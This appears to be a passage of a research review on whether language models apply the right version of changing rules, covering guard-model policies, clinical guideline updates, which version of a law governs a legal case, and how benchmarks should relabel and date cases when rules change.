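The Policy Shift Score doesn't seem to measure this failure at all. The Shift Split contains only one privacy policy, so no image there has a second privacy policy that could change the answer. This helps explain how the model's score on the split could stay at 70.4 while its accuracy dropped so far, and is a reason to report both.

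In other guard models too, training on changing policies evidently works best for policies that resemble the ones in training. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained models on records of an agent's actions, changing permissions, thresholds or exceptions in the policy while keeping the record fixed. Their 4-billion-parameter model was right on 89.3% of their own test cases and 71.8% of those in DynaBench, a test of conversations under custom rules. DynaGuard-8B did better on DynaBench, with 80.1%, than on their test, with 64.1%. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding one benchmark's training policies to a small guard model's data raised its score on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3 but barely changed its scores on two others.

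### Written policies and a newer model

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since those in the image test, so its scores no longer show how well the best systems perform. The closest test of a newer model uses text. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave five models a policy and records of an agent's actions, and asked whether the agent had acted safely. Four were small, cheap models, and the fifth was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

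When the team replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, each model changed between 32% and 71% of its verdicts, with GPT-5.6 Sol changing 59%. Of the 516 changed verdicts, all but one went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should. The team also reworded the policy in ways that three annotators agreed preserved its meaning. This changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond those that change when a model runs twice on the same prompt. Moving an exception to the front of the policy had the largest effect. Rewording caused no such additional changes for GPT-5.6 Sol, although 6.3% of its verdicts differed between identical runs.

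In Weng and colleagues' experiment, the smallest reaction to a real change was more than three times the largest reaction to a cosmetic one, so their figures don't support their conclusion that models react to both with comparable strength. The experiment also counted how many verdicts changed without checking whether each pair of verdicts was right, so a model that became far too lenient would also have done well.

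### Revised clinical guidelines

Unlike a guard model, which only has to say yes or no, a medical assistant has to write a recommendation, and it can detect that a guideline has changed and still get the new advice partly wrong. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. Their test set, ChronoEvo, published in October 2026, contains 1,709 changes to individual recommendations, taken from successive editions of clinical guidelines.

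The study had three conditions. In the first, the model received the clinical topic, the old recommendation and the relevant evidence from the new guideline, and had to update the recommendation. In the second, it received only the topic and the old recommendation, and in the third, only the topic. The main results all come from the first condition.

GPT-5 marked each answer on whether it reflected the direction of the change, whether it was clinically consistent with the new recommendation, and whether it included every clinically important part of the change. Suppose a guideline used to recommend a drug for all adults and now recommends it only for those over 65 with healthy kidneys. An answer that restricts the drug to people over 65 but leaves out the kidney requirement recognises the change but does not fully incorporate it.

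| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 55.1% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical model) | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

All 14 models had a gap between recognising a change and fully incorporating it. GPT-5.6 Sol had the smallest gap, at 20.1 percentage points. Larger versions of the same model generally gave better answers, but their gaps were hardly smaller.

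Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B failed to incorporate the change fully in 41.5% of its answers, far more often than it kept outdated content (5.9%) or mixed old and new advice incompatibly (4.5%). Other common errors included leaving out a condition, stating the recommendation too strongly or weakly, and applying it to the wrong patients. The model kept outdated content most often when a guideline changed the strength of a recommendation (10.7% of answers) or widened the group of patients it covered (10.6%), and least often when the recommendation was entirely new (3.0%). When one recommendation replaced another, the model recognised 94.5% of the changes but fully incorporated only 41.1%.

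Telling the model to prioritise the new evidence reduced outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% and raised clinical correctness from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full incorporation stayed almost the same, at 59.3%. That fits the other findings, because telling a model to prefer the new text doesn't help when it already does so but leaves out a condition.

The gap probably overstates the danger to patients. Two physicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers and found that 144 hadn't fully incorporated the change, but only 61 of those were clinically incorrect. The prompt also asked for a direct and concise recommendation, although the marking scheme required every important detail. Gemma-3-12B had the highest clinical correctness of the open-weight models but one of the lowest rates of full incorporation, so the two scores clearly measure different things. GPT-5.6 Sol still gave clinically incorrect answers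 about one time in twelve when the new evidence was provided.

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) compares how models perform with old, new and no guidance, which ChronoEvo's main results do not. It tests seven Gemini models, up to Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 630 patient cases based on recent changes in BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors. With no guideline, the models followed the current recommendation in 70.9% of cases on average. Web search raised this by 4.6 percentage points and the updated guideline by 15.0. With the outdated guideline, every model followed the current recommendation less often than with no guideline. Gemini models also wrote and graded the cases, which may have favoured the models tested, but that is unlikely to explain the drop with the outdated guideline.

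### Consequences for where to hold the rule

None of these experiments compared a rule in one model's prompt with the same rule trained into another model's weights, so they can't settle which is better. They do support keeping the rule outside the weights, provided the model can apply the rule it is given. Llama Guard 4 would have made nearly the same decisions after almost any edit to its policy. If a company relied on a model like that, the changes recorded in its versioned policy file would have little effect on the model's decisions.

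Training made PolicyShiftGuard, like gpt-oss-safeguard, better at applying rules that are not stored in its weights. A company using it would need to retrain it mainly when a new rule had an unfamiliar form, whereas the clinical-contrast training described earlier would have to be repeated every time the rules were revised.

The Gemini results are also a reason to keep supplied documents up to date. The more closely a model follows the text it is given, the more harm an outdated document does. A hospital that forgets to replace an old guideline may get worse advice than one that supplies no guideline.

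It is unclear how far these results extend to law. The image policies are short lists of visible things, without the cross-references and questions of hardship in German tenancy law. Even the medical test gave each model the relevant passage, and Zeng and colleagues did not test whether models could find the right guideline and decide which version applies to a particular patient.

If its field has no benchmark, a company can build matched pairs from its own cases. The retailer that shortened its refund period could take a request made on day 20 and run it once with the 30-day policy and once with the 14-day policy. The assistant passes only if it grants the refund under the first policy and refuses it under the second.

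## Do models apply the version of the law that governs the case?

In the image and guideline tests, the researchers supplied the governing text, but users rarely do, so an assistant usually has to find or recall the right version.

An instruction to always use current law would be wrong for a great many cases. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) compared 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts with the statute book of September 2026. In 51% of the decisions, and 67% of the Supreme Court's, the court cited at least one section that the legislature had since amended or repealed.

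One of these decisions, from 2014, concerned an insured woman who died without a spouse, children or living parents. Her sister claimed the lump sum from the Social Security Fund, and the court refused because the section then in force did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. When the team gave a model the current text, it awarded the money to the sister. When they gave it the text in force in 2014, it reached the same result as the court.

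### Non-retroactivity and its exceptions

Under the principle of non-retroactivity, a law does not govern events that happened before it took effect. Kryvoi and Matos (2021), in *Non-Retroactivity as a General Principle of Law*, trace the principle to Roman law and to Cicero's argument that people should be able to rely on the law without the state later interfering with their rights. They conclude that it binds states in criminal law, where most if not all legal systems recognise it, but find no general principle of non-retroactivity in administrative law. States can make retroactive regulations for legitimate public aims, and some recent ones impose liability for past environmental harm or withdraw subsidies. Always applying the law in force when the events happened would therefore also lead to errors.

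China's Civil Code replaced the Contract Law and several other statutes on 1 January 2021. Under the transition rules, the older law governs facts from before that date, but the Code governs facts that continue past it (Conventus Law, 2021). Law.asia's *Contract interpretation* notes that the Contract Law therefore still applies to earlier legal acts. If two firms signed a contract in 2019 for deliveries until 2022, the Contract Law would generally govern a dispute over a delivery missed in 2020, and the Code would govern a dispute over one missed in 2022.

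The Chinese rules make exceptions for new provisions that fill a gap or protect a party better. They also let a court use a more specific provision of the Code to explain its reasoning while the older law still decides the dispute.

### The German statute study

The tenant's email objection comes from a set of 312 questions that Prior and colleagues wrote to test whether models use the right version of German law. The set has three types of question:

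- 115 questions depend on an amendment made after November 2024, which was later than the training data of the two models tested on them. The tenant's email is one of these.
- 113 questions depend on an older version of one provision. In March 2017, for example, a police officer orders a blood sample from a drunk driver without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful then, but an amendment that August gave the police this power for certain traffic offences.
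- 84 questions need several provisions, at least one of them in an older version. In one, an auditor's negligence in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The company can recover only €1 million, because the legislature raised the limit to €1.5 million later.

For each single-provision question, a program picked a random section from one of six statutes and paired two consecutive versions of it. If Gemini 3 Pro Preview judged that the difference was not substantive, the program tried again. Gemini then wrote a case and an answer, choosing a date that placed the facts under the intended version. For the questions with several provisions, Gemini first drafted an undated case under current law and then added a date that made an older version apply.

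Two senior law students and a lawyer reviewed 697 questions and rejected more than half. Some of the rejected questions rested on editorial changes, had the same result under both versions of the law, or combined several separate issues. Others had legal errors in the answer. Other automatically generated tests of this kind are likely to need a similar amount of checking.

### Date extraction and version filtering

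Prior and colleagues tested the models unaided, with web search, and with two forms of retrieval that filter the law by date. The filtered systems work as follows:

1. A search pattern finds the date in the question.
2. The model names the statute that applies.
3. The system excludes every version that was not in force on that date.
4. It selects the relevant sections. One system retrieves the six passages closest in meaning to the question, and the other shows the model the statute's table of contents and lets it choose.
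5. The model receives the full text of the selected sections and answers.

The date for the blood sample is 3 March 2017, so the filter removes the version that took effect on 24 August. The model receives only the version that requires a judge's order and does not need information about the later change in the law.

The table gives the percentage of answers with the right outcome, followed by the percentage with fully correct reasoning.

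| Questions and model | Unaided | Web search | Date filter, table of contents | Date filter, closest passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After cutoff, ChatGPT-5.1 | 40 / 0 | 47 / 3 | 83 / 46 | 83 / 50 |
| After cutoff, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 / 0 | 63 / 17 | 83 / 50 | 87 / 51 |
| Older law, ChatGPT-5.2 | 50 / 12 | 47 / 26 | 73 / 48 | 73 / 45 |
| Older law, Claude Opus 4.5 | 35 / 4 | 64 / 42 | 81 / 49 | 79 / 53 |
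| Older law, DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 / 4 | 40 / 5 | 44 / 26 | 50 / 34 |
| Several provisions, ChatGPT-5.2 | 43 / 5 | 39 / 8 | 62 / 29 | 57 / 18 |
| Several provisions, Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 / 0 | 64 / 32 | 79 / 37 | 74 / 29 |
| Several provisions, DeepSeek V3.2 | 27 / 0 | 30 / 1 | 45 / 12 | 39 / 7 |

Filtered retrieval gave the best outcomes for every model and type of question, and which of the two systems selected the sections made little difference. Even with filtering, DeepSeek reached the right outcome at most half the time, and no model's reasoning was fully correct in much more than half its answers.

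The unaided scores are slightly too harsh. The prompt told models to answer only from the legal texts provided, and to give a fixed refusal if these were insufficient. The unaided setting provided no texts, so refusing was arguably the correct response. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 of the 115 questions after the cutoff and got 28 of the other 93 right. Excluding the refusals raises its score from 24% to 30%.

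Prior and colleagues also removed the date filter for a subset of questions. They report a "substantial drop" in accuracy but give no figure, so their study does not show how much of the gain came from the filter and how much from supplying statutory text at all.

### How much the filter contributes

Two other studies measured the filter's effect, with very different results. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) tested eleven models on 209 questions about French tax law, each about a figure such as a rate or threshold on a given date. The models answered 2.7% correctly on average when given the current version of the right article, and 98.3% when a search system found the article and supplied the version for the date in question.

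The low figure is largely a result of how the questions were selected, as Cymbler and colleagues acknowledge. They kept only questions that no model had answered from memory, and for all but one of these the current text did not contain the answer. The high figure is more informative because it shows that a model with the right version of a tax article can almost always find the number in it.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues used ordinary court decisions, which better show how much using the wrong version of a law lowers the quality of answers across a whole caseload. They gave 13 open-weight models the sections that the court had cited, either as they stood on the day of the decision or as they stand now. Three AI judges then graded the answers on the 10-point scale of Thailand's bar examiners. Where the legislature had amended a section, scores were 0.25 points lower with the current text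 than with the earlier text. Where it had repealed a section, so that there was no current text to supply, they were 0.79 points lower. Amendments that changed the rule at issue lowered scores by 0.45 points, while those that changed only the wording did not lower them.

When the models had to search for the law themselves, a date filter raised their scores by 0.11 points on amended law and 0.47 points on repealed law. The gain was limited because the search found the sections the court used only 48% of the time even with the filter, and some models hardly searched.

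The effects are much smaller than in the French study because bar examiners grade a whole legal argument, most of which an amendment leaves unchanged. Applying the wrong version of the law makes a one-number answer wrong, but it can leave the verdict and much of the reasoning in a long opinion intact, which also makes the error harder to notice.

A date filter also depends on being given the right date. Akarajaradwong and colleagues use the date of the decision, but the events happened earlier. If a court ruled in 2016 on events of 2012 and the legislature had changed the rule in 2014, their filter would supply the 2014 text when the 2012 text may govern. A question can also contain several dates. If a German landlord gave notice on 20 December 2024 and the tenant objected by email on 5 January 2025, the date of the email determines which rule on the form of an objection applies. A system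 that used the first date in the question would wrongly treat the email as invalid. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* also points out that someone has to decide which event counts before any such filter can be applied.

Web search gives no such control. In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that search agents seldom put a date in their queries. They trained a small agent on Chinese legal questions from different periods and gave it a store of 16 statutes, with each version labelled with the dates it was in force. It made more than 500 searches that mentioned a date, compared with 97 to 227 for comparable agents. One inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004 was about whether a recorded will could override a notarised one. Filtering by date returned the old Inheritance Law, which did not allow this. The agents without the filter applied the Civil Code and reached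 the opposite answer.

### What the outcome scores hide

Many of the German questions ask whether something was valid or lawful, so a model that guesses will be right about half the time. The reviewers kept only questions on which the other version of the law gives a different result, so a model that carefully applied the outdated law would score close to zero. ChatGPT-5.1 scored 40% on the questions after its cutoff, with no fully correct reasoning, which looks like a mixture of outdated law and lucky guesses rather than knowledge of 40% of the new law. The model fully applied the right version in only 14% of its answers.

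Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, marked the answers. To check its marking, a legal expert independently marked 192 answers to 48 of the questions. Their agreement, measured by kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.75 overall. It was 0.86 on outcomes but only 0.55 on whether the answer cited the correct provisions. The outcome figures are therefore fairly reliable.

Cymbler and colleagues object to using models as judges in this field, and name the German study. A judge that shares the tested models' preference for current law might accept an answer that quotes the current figure when an older one applies, so they use a program to check for the exact number. The model judge in the German study had a reference answer to compare with, which reduces this risk. But it agreed least with the expert (0.70) on single-provision questions about older law, and most (0.82)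 on questions about new amendments. This pattern fits the objection, though a check by one expert on 48 questions is too small to confirm it.

### TALD-Bench

*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* tests models on TALD-Bench, a set of 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. Half were decided under the new Civil Code and half under the statutes it replaced. The model receives the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and lists the provisions that apply. The court's citations are the reference answer.

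Let yᵢ be the version of provision i that the court applied and ŷᵢ the version that the model cited, with −1 meaning that the provision does not apply. The score for a case is

score = Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ ≠ −1] / |{ i : yᵢ ≠ −1 or ŷᵢ ≠ −1 }|

that is, the number of provisions cited in the right version, divided by the number that either the court or the model cited. Suppose the court applied the old versions of provisions A and B. A model cites the old version of A, the Civil Code's version of B and an unrelated provision C. One of three provisions is right, so the score is 1/3. A model that cites the Code's versions of A and B scores 0, although it identified both legal issues.

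The team tested nine models from 2025 and early 2026 on repeated samples of 100 cases from each half. All nine ran in a reasoning mode, set to high or maximum effort where effort was adjustable. The last column shows the effect of adding a short reminder to the prompt.

| Model | New-law cases | Old-law cases | Old-law cases with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 84% | 14% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 1% | 11% |
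| LegalOne-8B (legal model) | 80% | 9% | 28% |
| Qwen3-80B | 80% | 3% | 39% |
| GLM-4.7 | 79% | 8% | 34% |
| Qwen3-30B | 77% | 2% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75% | 9% | 39% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 15% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 24% | 42% |

In 69% to 94% of its errors, each model cited the Civil Code where an older statute governed. The reverse error made up at most 14%. A test drawn only from recent events would not have revealed the problem and would have ranked Claude Opus 4.6 second.

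### Missing knowledge, habit or wording

The team concludes that missing legal knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason the models failed. To test whether the models knew the old law, the team showed them 50 provisions and asked whether each came from the Civil Code or an earlier statute. The models were right 88% to 100% of the time. Every model also scored above 80% on 16 questions about the transition rules. Guessing would have scored about 50% on both tests.

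Recognising a provision is easier than recalling it, however. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LexKairos*, gave models the name of a Chinese statute and a date. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether a given version was in force on that date 91% of the time, but it named the version in force only 59% of the time, and the best model did so 61% of the time. Fan and colleagues asked models to recite articles as they stood in a particular year. The models did best on versions from 2021 and 2022, near the end of their training data, and worse on older and newer ones. So a model may well recognise that a law changed, and roughly how, without being able to reproduce the version that applies.

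The effect of the reminder is the best evidence that habit matters. The reminder was an instruction to consider when the events took place and to "pay attention to issues of retroactivity". It contained no legal rule and no clue about the case, yet it raised every score in the table, several of them by more than 30 points. A longer hint that also summarised non-retroactivity and its exceptions raised most models' scores further, though by less than the reminder had. Qwen3-80B, for example, went from 39% to 51%.

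But the team tested the hints only on old-law cases. A hint that made a model cite older statutes in every case would also raise those scores, but it would make the model's answers on new-law cases worse. As with the matched policies for images, a fair test would require the model to get both kinds of case right.

The wording of the task may also have contributed, because a model could read the standard prompt's phrase "if you encounter the following legal case" as referring to a case that arises today. A careful lawyer should still infer from the facts that the older law applies. But the reminder corrects both this misreading and any habit of applying current law, so the experiment can't separate the two. Stating the date of the judgment without mentioning retroactivity would help separate them. Neither explanation accounts for the whole gap, since even with hints most models scored below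 50% on old-law cases.

General reasoning ability was a poor guide to how well a model did on old-law cases. The team compared old-law scores with results on benchmarks in science, general academic knowledge and programming, and found rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.19 (1 means an identical ordering). The small Qwen3-30B, with no reasoning mode, had the highest score on old-law cases without a hint, at 29%. With the short reminder, the correlations rose to between 0.47 and 0.70. Reasoning seems to help once something prompts the model to consider dates, although these figures come from only 10 to 13 model configurations.

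The team also measured how uncertain four open-weight models were about their next word when writing about versions of the law. Hints made all four less certain as well as more accurate. This fits the idea that models normally settle on the new law too quickly, but it doesn't prove that they weighed the alternatives.

### Newer law or familiar law

Both studies found models applying newer law to older events, but models in the German study also applied outdated law when a rule had been amended after their training cutoff. TALD-Bench could not reveal this second error because the Civil Code had been in force for years before any of its nine models appeared. Models may fall back on the version of the law they saw most in training, which would be too new for a dispute from 2016 and too old for a rule that changed last month. This would explain both errors and fits the recitation scores that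 Fan and colleagues found.

Prior and colleagues acknowledge that their German evidence for a preference for newer law as such is mixed. They split the questions about older law into two groups at October 2014. With web search, models scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) on the more recent group. In the other settings the difference was only about 0.05, which could be chance. Prior and colleagues therefore suspect that the difference arises because search engines favour fresh pages, rather than because the models prefer recent law.

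That comparison is also indirect, because every question in both groups concerns superseded law. The study did not test the same models on matching questions under current law, so some of the low scores may be due to hard questions. TALD-Bench compares old-law and new-law cases, and its gap is so large that difficulty probably doesn't explain it. The German set's answers were checked more thoroughly, since experts reviewed every question. For TALD-Bench, a program extracted the courts' citations, and two legally trained team members checked about 1% of the judgments.

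### Newer models

All five models in the German study date from 2025, so their unaided scores are weak evidence of how the best current systems perform. TALD-Bench later added models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families. Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting scored 32% on old-law cases and 72% on new-law cases. GPT-5.6 Sol did best at its medium setting, with 41% and 68%. These are large improvements on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but every configuration still did better on new-law cases.

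A little reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on old-law cases from 12% to 41% but lowered its score on new-law cases from 79% to 69%. The average of the two scores still rose from 46% to 55%, so the model had become better at choosing between versions as well as more likely to cite old law. More reasoning did not help further, and at the highest setting its old-law score fell to 33%.

The newest results come from the Thai leaderboard of November 2026, which graded models against the law in force when each case was decided. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 out of 10 when given the decision date but no statutory text, and 7.78 with a date-filtered search. In about 70% of the cases in the full test, the law has changed since the decision or the statute that applied had already been repealed, so a model with these scores can probably recall a good deal of superseded law. But Akarajaradwong and colleagues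 gave the current text of changed sections only to the 13 open-weight models, not to the leading ones, so it is unknown how often the leading models would detect that a text they are given is too new for the case.

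## How should test sets be relabelled and versioned when rules change?

Suppose a test set has 1,000 yes-or-no cases and a new rule reverses the correct answer to 100 of them. One assistant ignores the change. It is right 90% of the time under the old rule, so it scores 90% on the stale labels. On current labels it still gets 810 of the 900 unaffected cases right, but only 10 of the 100 flipped ones, namely those it used to get wrong. Its total is 820, or 82%. A second assistant applies the new rule to every case and is right 90% of the time under that rule. It scores 90% on the current labels and 82% on the stale ones. (The numbers are invented, and they assume that both assistants are equally accurate on flipped and unflipped cases.)

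An evaluator who forgets to update the labels therefore ranks the two assistants in the wrong order. Updating the labels fixes the ranking, but the eight-point gap still understates the difference, because the change doesn't affect 900 of the cases. Both assistants score 90% on those 900, but on the 100 flipped cases one scores 10% and the other 90%.

The overall score becomes even less informative when a rule affects fewer cases. Let a be an assistant's accuracy under the rule it applies and f the share of labels that flip. Its score under the other rule is

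a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f = a − f(2a − 1)

With 10 flipped cases instead of 100, the outdated assistant scores 89.2% on current labels, and chance alone could easily produce a 0.8-point difference on a test of this size. The evaluator should therefore score the flipped cases separately and, if an amendment flips only a few, write more cases that depend on that amendment.

### How many labels go out of date

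Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured outdated labels in five popular tests of factual knowledge. One of them, SelfAware, still gives China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it. Labels based on rules go out of date in the same way.

The team used a language model to pick out time-sensitive questions, meaning those whose answers can change, and searched Wikipedia and the web for the current answers. For question i, let yᵢ be the label in the test set, yᵢ* the current answer and ŷᵢ the model's answer, and let N be the number of time-sensitive questions. The Dataset Drift Score is the share of these questions whose labels are out of date:

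DDS = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[yᵢ ≠ yᵢ*]

The Evaluation Misleading Rate is the share on which a model gives the current answer and loses the mark for it:

EMR = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ* and ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ]

| Test set | Released | Dataset Drift Score | Evaluation Misleading Rate, eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% | 9–20% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% | 8–17% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% | 10–24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% | 8–23% |
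| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% | 11–22% |

In July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive labels were out of date, depending on the test set. A test set's age did not reliably predict how outdated it was. Natural Questions had a smaller share of outdated labels than SelfAware, which is four years newer.

The misleading rate counts only marks that a model unfairly loses. In the 1,000-case example, it is 9% for the adapted assistant and 1% for the outdated one, and it leaves out the 90 marks that the outdated assistant gains for answers that are no longer correct. Jiang and colleagues' third measure, the Temporal Alignment Gap, includes both lost and gained marks. It is a model's score on the current answers minus its score on the old labels, which is +8 points for the adapted assistant and −8 for the outdated one. In the experiment, 70% of the gaps were positive.

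The exact figures are uncertain. When people checked a sample of the retrieved answers, about 90% were right, so some labels that the team counted as outdated may still be correct. GPT-4o-mini had a misleading rate of 24.06% on Natural Questions, where 24.19% of the labels were outdated, so it matched the "current" answer on nearly every question with an outdated label. This is probably because it had also extracted those answers from the search results, so it was partly scored against its own output. All eight models date from 2023 and 2024, and the other seven are small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Stronger models would probably give more of the current answers and lose more marks on the same labels.

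BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and many of these passages contain the old fact. Adding the passage therefore moved one model's alignment gap from +2.7 to −12.2 points. If an evaluator updated BoolQ's labels but not its passages, a model would lose marks for relying on the text it was given. The same would happen with a legal test question that quotes the old section 574b.

### Leaving, deleting, correcting or dating a case

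An evaluator who finds a stale label can leave the case unchanged, delete the case, correct the label, or keep the old label and add a new one, with a date on each. The table applies these four practices to the invented test set. It adds a third assistant, which picks the rule version by date and is also right 90% of the time.

| Practice | Ignores the change | Applies the new rule to everything | Picks the rule by date |
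|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the 100 cases alone | 90% | 82% | 82% |
| Delete them | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Correct their labels | 82% | 90% | 90% |
| Keep both versions: score on flipped cases with old dates, then new dates | 90%, 10% | 10%, 90% | 90%, 90% |

If a test set is left unchanged when a rule changes, its scores remain comparable from year to year only in the sense that they all measure agreement with the old rule. An assistant that adapts to the new rule will appear to have got worse.

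Deleting cases whose answers are out of date also removes the evidence of whether an assistant has adapted to the new rules. GerLayQA contains about 21,000 laypeople's questions about German civil law, each paired with a lawyer's answer. Prior and colleagues point out that its makers removed every question that relied on a statute amended since. The remaining answers were safe to use, but the test could no longer detect whether an assistant was relying on outdated law. If evaluators repeat this after every reform, the test shrinks and increasingly covers only law that has not changed. They also have to recompute older scores on the smaller set before comparing them with new ones.

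Deleting test cases can favour some models over others. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) identified seven airline tasks in the second version of τ-bench, the customer-service test, for which the written policy supports more than one answer. Removing them raised GPT-5's score from 60.0% to 64.5% but raised the other two models' scores by less than one point each. The "clean" version of the airline test on Princeton HAL's leaderboard for AI agents keeps only 26 of the original 50 tasks because, according to its *Benchmark* page, the rest have problems such as faulty answers or unclear instructions. Princeton HAL still publishes results on all 50 separately, so readers can see what the deletion changed. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026), an audit of nine tests of rule-based decisions, recommends reporting the number of cases before and after any exclusion.

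Correcting labels gives the right ranking today, but the new scores can't be compared with earlier ones, and the difference can be large. *SABER* (2025), a paper on preventing agents' mistakes, corrects τ-bench and reports three models' scores on both versions. On the airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 went from 51.3% to 72.1%, a Qwen3 model from 49.3% to 58.5%, and GPT-5 from 45.3% to 78.9%, which moved it from last place to first. The corrected labels account for an unknown part of these gains, because the team also clarified many of the customers' instructions and had to run the models again.

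Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the third version of the test, includes many of these fixes. Cao compared it with the second version and found that 29 of the 50 airline tasks had changed but the policy's wording had not. In one fix, the answer key no longer awards a certificate to the delayed passenger who wants to keep her booking. Choi and colleagues, however, judged the old key to be right and the written clause wrong. So before correcting a label, an evaluator has to ask the rule's owner whether the label or the written rule is wrong.

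Cao objects that the fixes give opposite answers under the same clause. A customer with a basic ticket, which doesn't allow flight changes, may upgrade it and then change the flight in one task but not in another. The answers are less inconsistent than they seem, because the first customer asks for the upgrade and the second refuses it. Both follow from Cao's own proposed wording, which forbids an agent to suggest the upgrade unless the customer requests it. But until the policy includes such a sentence, anyone writing a new task will have to guess how the clause applies.

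These fixes corrected labels that had always been wrong, and such labels need replacing for every date. When a rule changes, the old label is still right for facts from before the change, so an evaluator who overwrites it loses a valid test case about the old law.

Outsiders can trace how labels are corrected in *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), a medical benchmark that tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as who qualifies for a subsidised medicine. For each question, Epstein stored the source, the date he accessed it, the sentence that supports the answer and the date the rule took effect. A program fetches the source again and checks that the sentence is still there. Even so, one answer, on acute rheumatic fever, didn't match the current guideline. This kind of check can confirm that an old page hasn't changed but miss a new edition published elsewhere.

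Epstein corrected the answer in October 2026 and rescored the stored replies without rerunning any model. He could do this only for replies to prompts that contained just the question. Each model had also answered with the governing clause in its prompt, and he left those results blank for the corrected question, presumably because the clause was outdated. His list of releases shows which scores are comparable. For example, two early releases changed how some questions were scored, while two later ones only added models.

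On AusClinBench, 684 of the models' 791 failures disappeared when the models received the clause. Epstein notes that such a failure doesn't show whether a model remembered an older rule or no rule at all. A stored copy of the test set's previous answer would help distinguish these cases, which is one reason to keep every dated version.

Keeping dated versions also makes scores easiest to compare over time. A score on the law of December 2024 means the same thing in 2026 as in 2030, and an amendment adds cases without changing existing ones. Of the four practices, only this one distinguishes an assistant that takes dates into account from one that applies the newest rule to everything. But it requires old versions of the law, which can be hard to find. Germany has no official machine-readable archive of its past consolidated statutes, so Prior and colleagues relied on a private website. Asking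 a language model to rebuild the text from amending acts is risky. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a test in which models reproduced the amended text exactly in 50% of cases after one amendment and 21% after a chain of them. Some of those errors may be trivial, but an evaluator can't know which without checking.

The dates have to appear in the question as well as the answer key. Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels in PolicyGuardBench, a test of whether agents broke a policy. In the stricter of its two versions, any model that always gives the same answer to the same input must disagree with at least 61 test labels. The cause is unclear, but may be that summaries omit relevant details. Adding new labels to old, undated questions would create the same conflict.

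### When stale labels block a correct update

Companies also use test sets to decide whether a change to a system may go live. Akhtyamov simulated this for a credit pipeline.

The simulation used 23,000 synthetic alerts about company owners. Each owner's name matched an entry of some type, such as a formal designation, negative press coverage or political office. The screen flagged an owner if that type of match counted and the owner's stake was at least 25%. After 70% of the alerts, the rule changed in one of three ways:

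- Threshold: the minimum stake rose to 30%, 40% or 50%.
- Scope: some types of match stopped counting, starting with low-grade press coverage.
- Structure: the 25% now applied to the effective stake, found by multiplying the holdings along a chain of companies. Someone who owns 60% of a firm that owns 40% of another has an effective stake of 24%, so the old rule flags this person and the new one doesn't.

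Each change made the existing screen flag too many people. A program then proposed edits to the screen, and an approval test tried each one on stored cases from before the change. An edit had to meet two conditions:

1. It had to reduce the type of error that prompted it. If the edit corrects b errors and introduces c new ones among the n cases where such an error is possible, the reduction is (b − c)/n. The lower end of its 95% confidence interval had to be above zero.
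2. It could spoil at most 0.5% of the cases that the current screen got right.

In one run, the program proposed ignoring formal designations altogether. Among 4,561 cases, this would have removed 287 false alarms and added 4, a net reduction of 6.2 percentage points, which met the first condition. But it would also have made 864 of 6,696 correct decisions wrong, mostly by clearing people the screen should flag, so it failed the test.

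The stored cases initially had labels from the old rule. Akhtyamov's solution is for compliance staff to write the new rule as a short program, which computes new labels from the recorded facts. Programs produced the labels in PolicyShiftBench in a similar way. The table compares this method with keeping the old labels, and with dropping the test and accepting any edit that reduced the visible errors in recent alerts. Each row covers 90 runs.

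| Approval method | Edits proposed | Approved | Harmful edits approved | Times it rejected the exactly correct screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test with current labels | 7,449 | 144 | 0 | 25 |
| Test with stale labels | 8,490 | 0 | 0 | 470 |
| No test, visible errors only | 5,353 | 550 | 309 | 0 |

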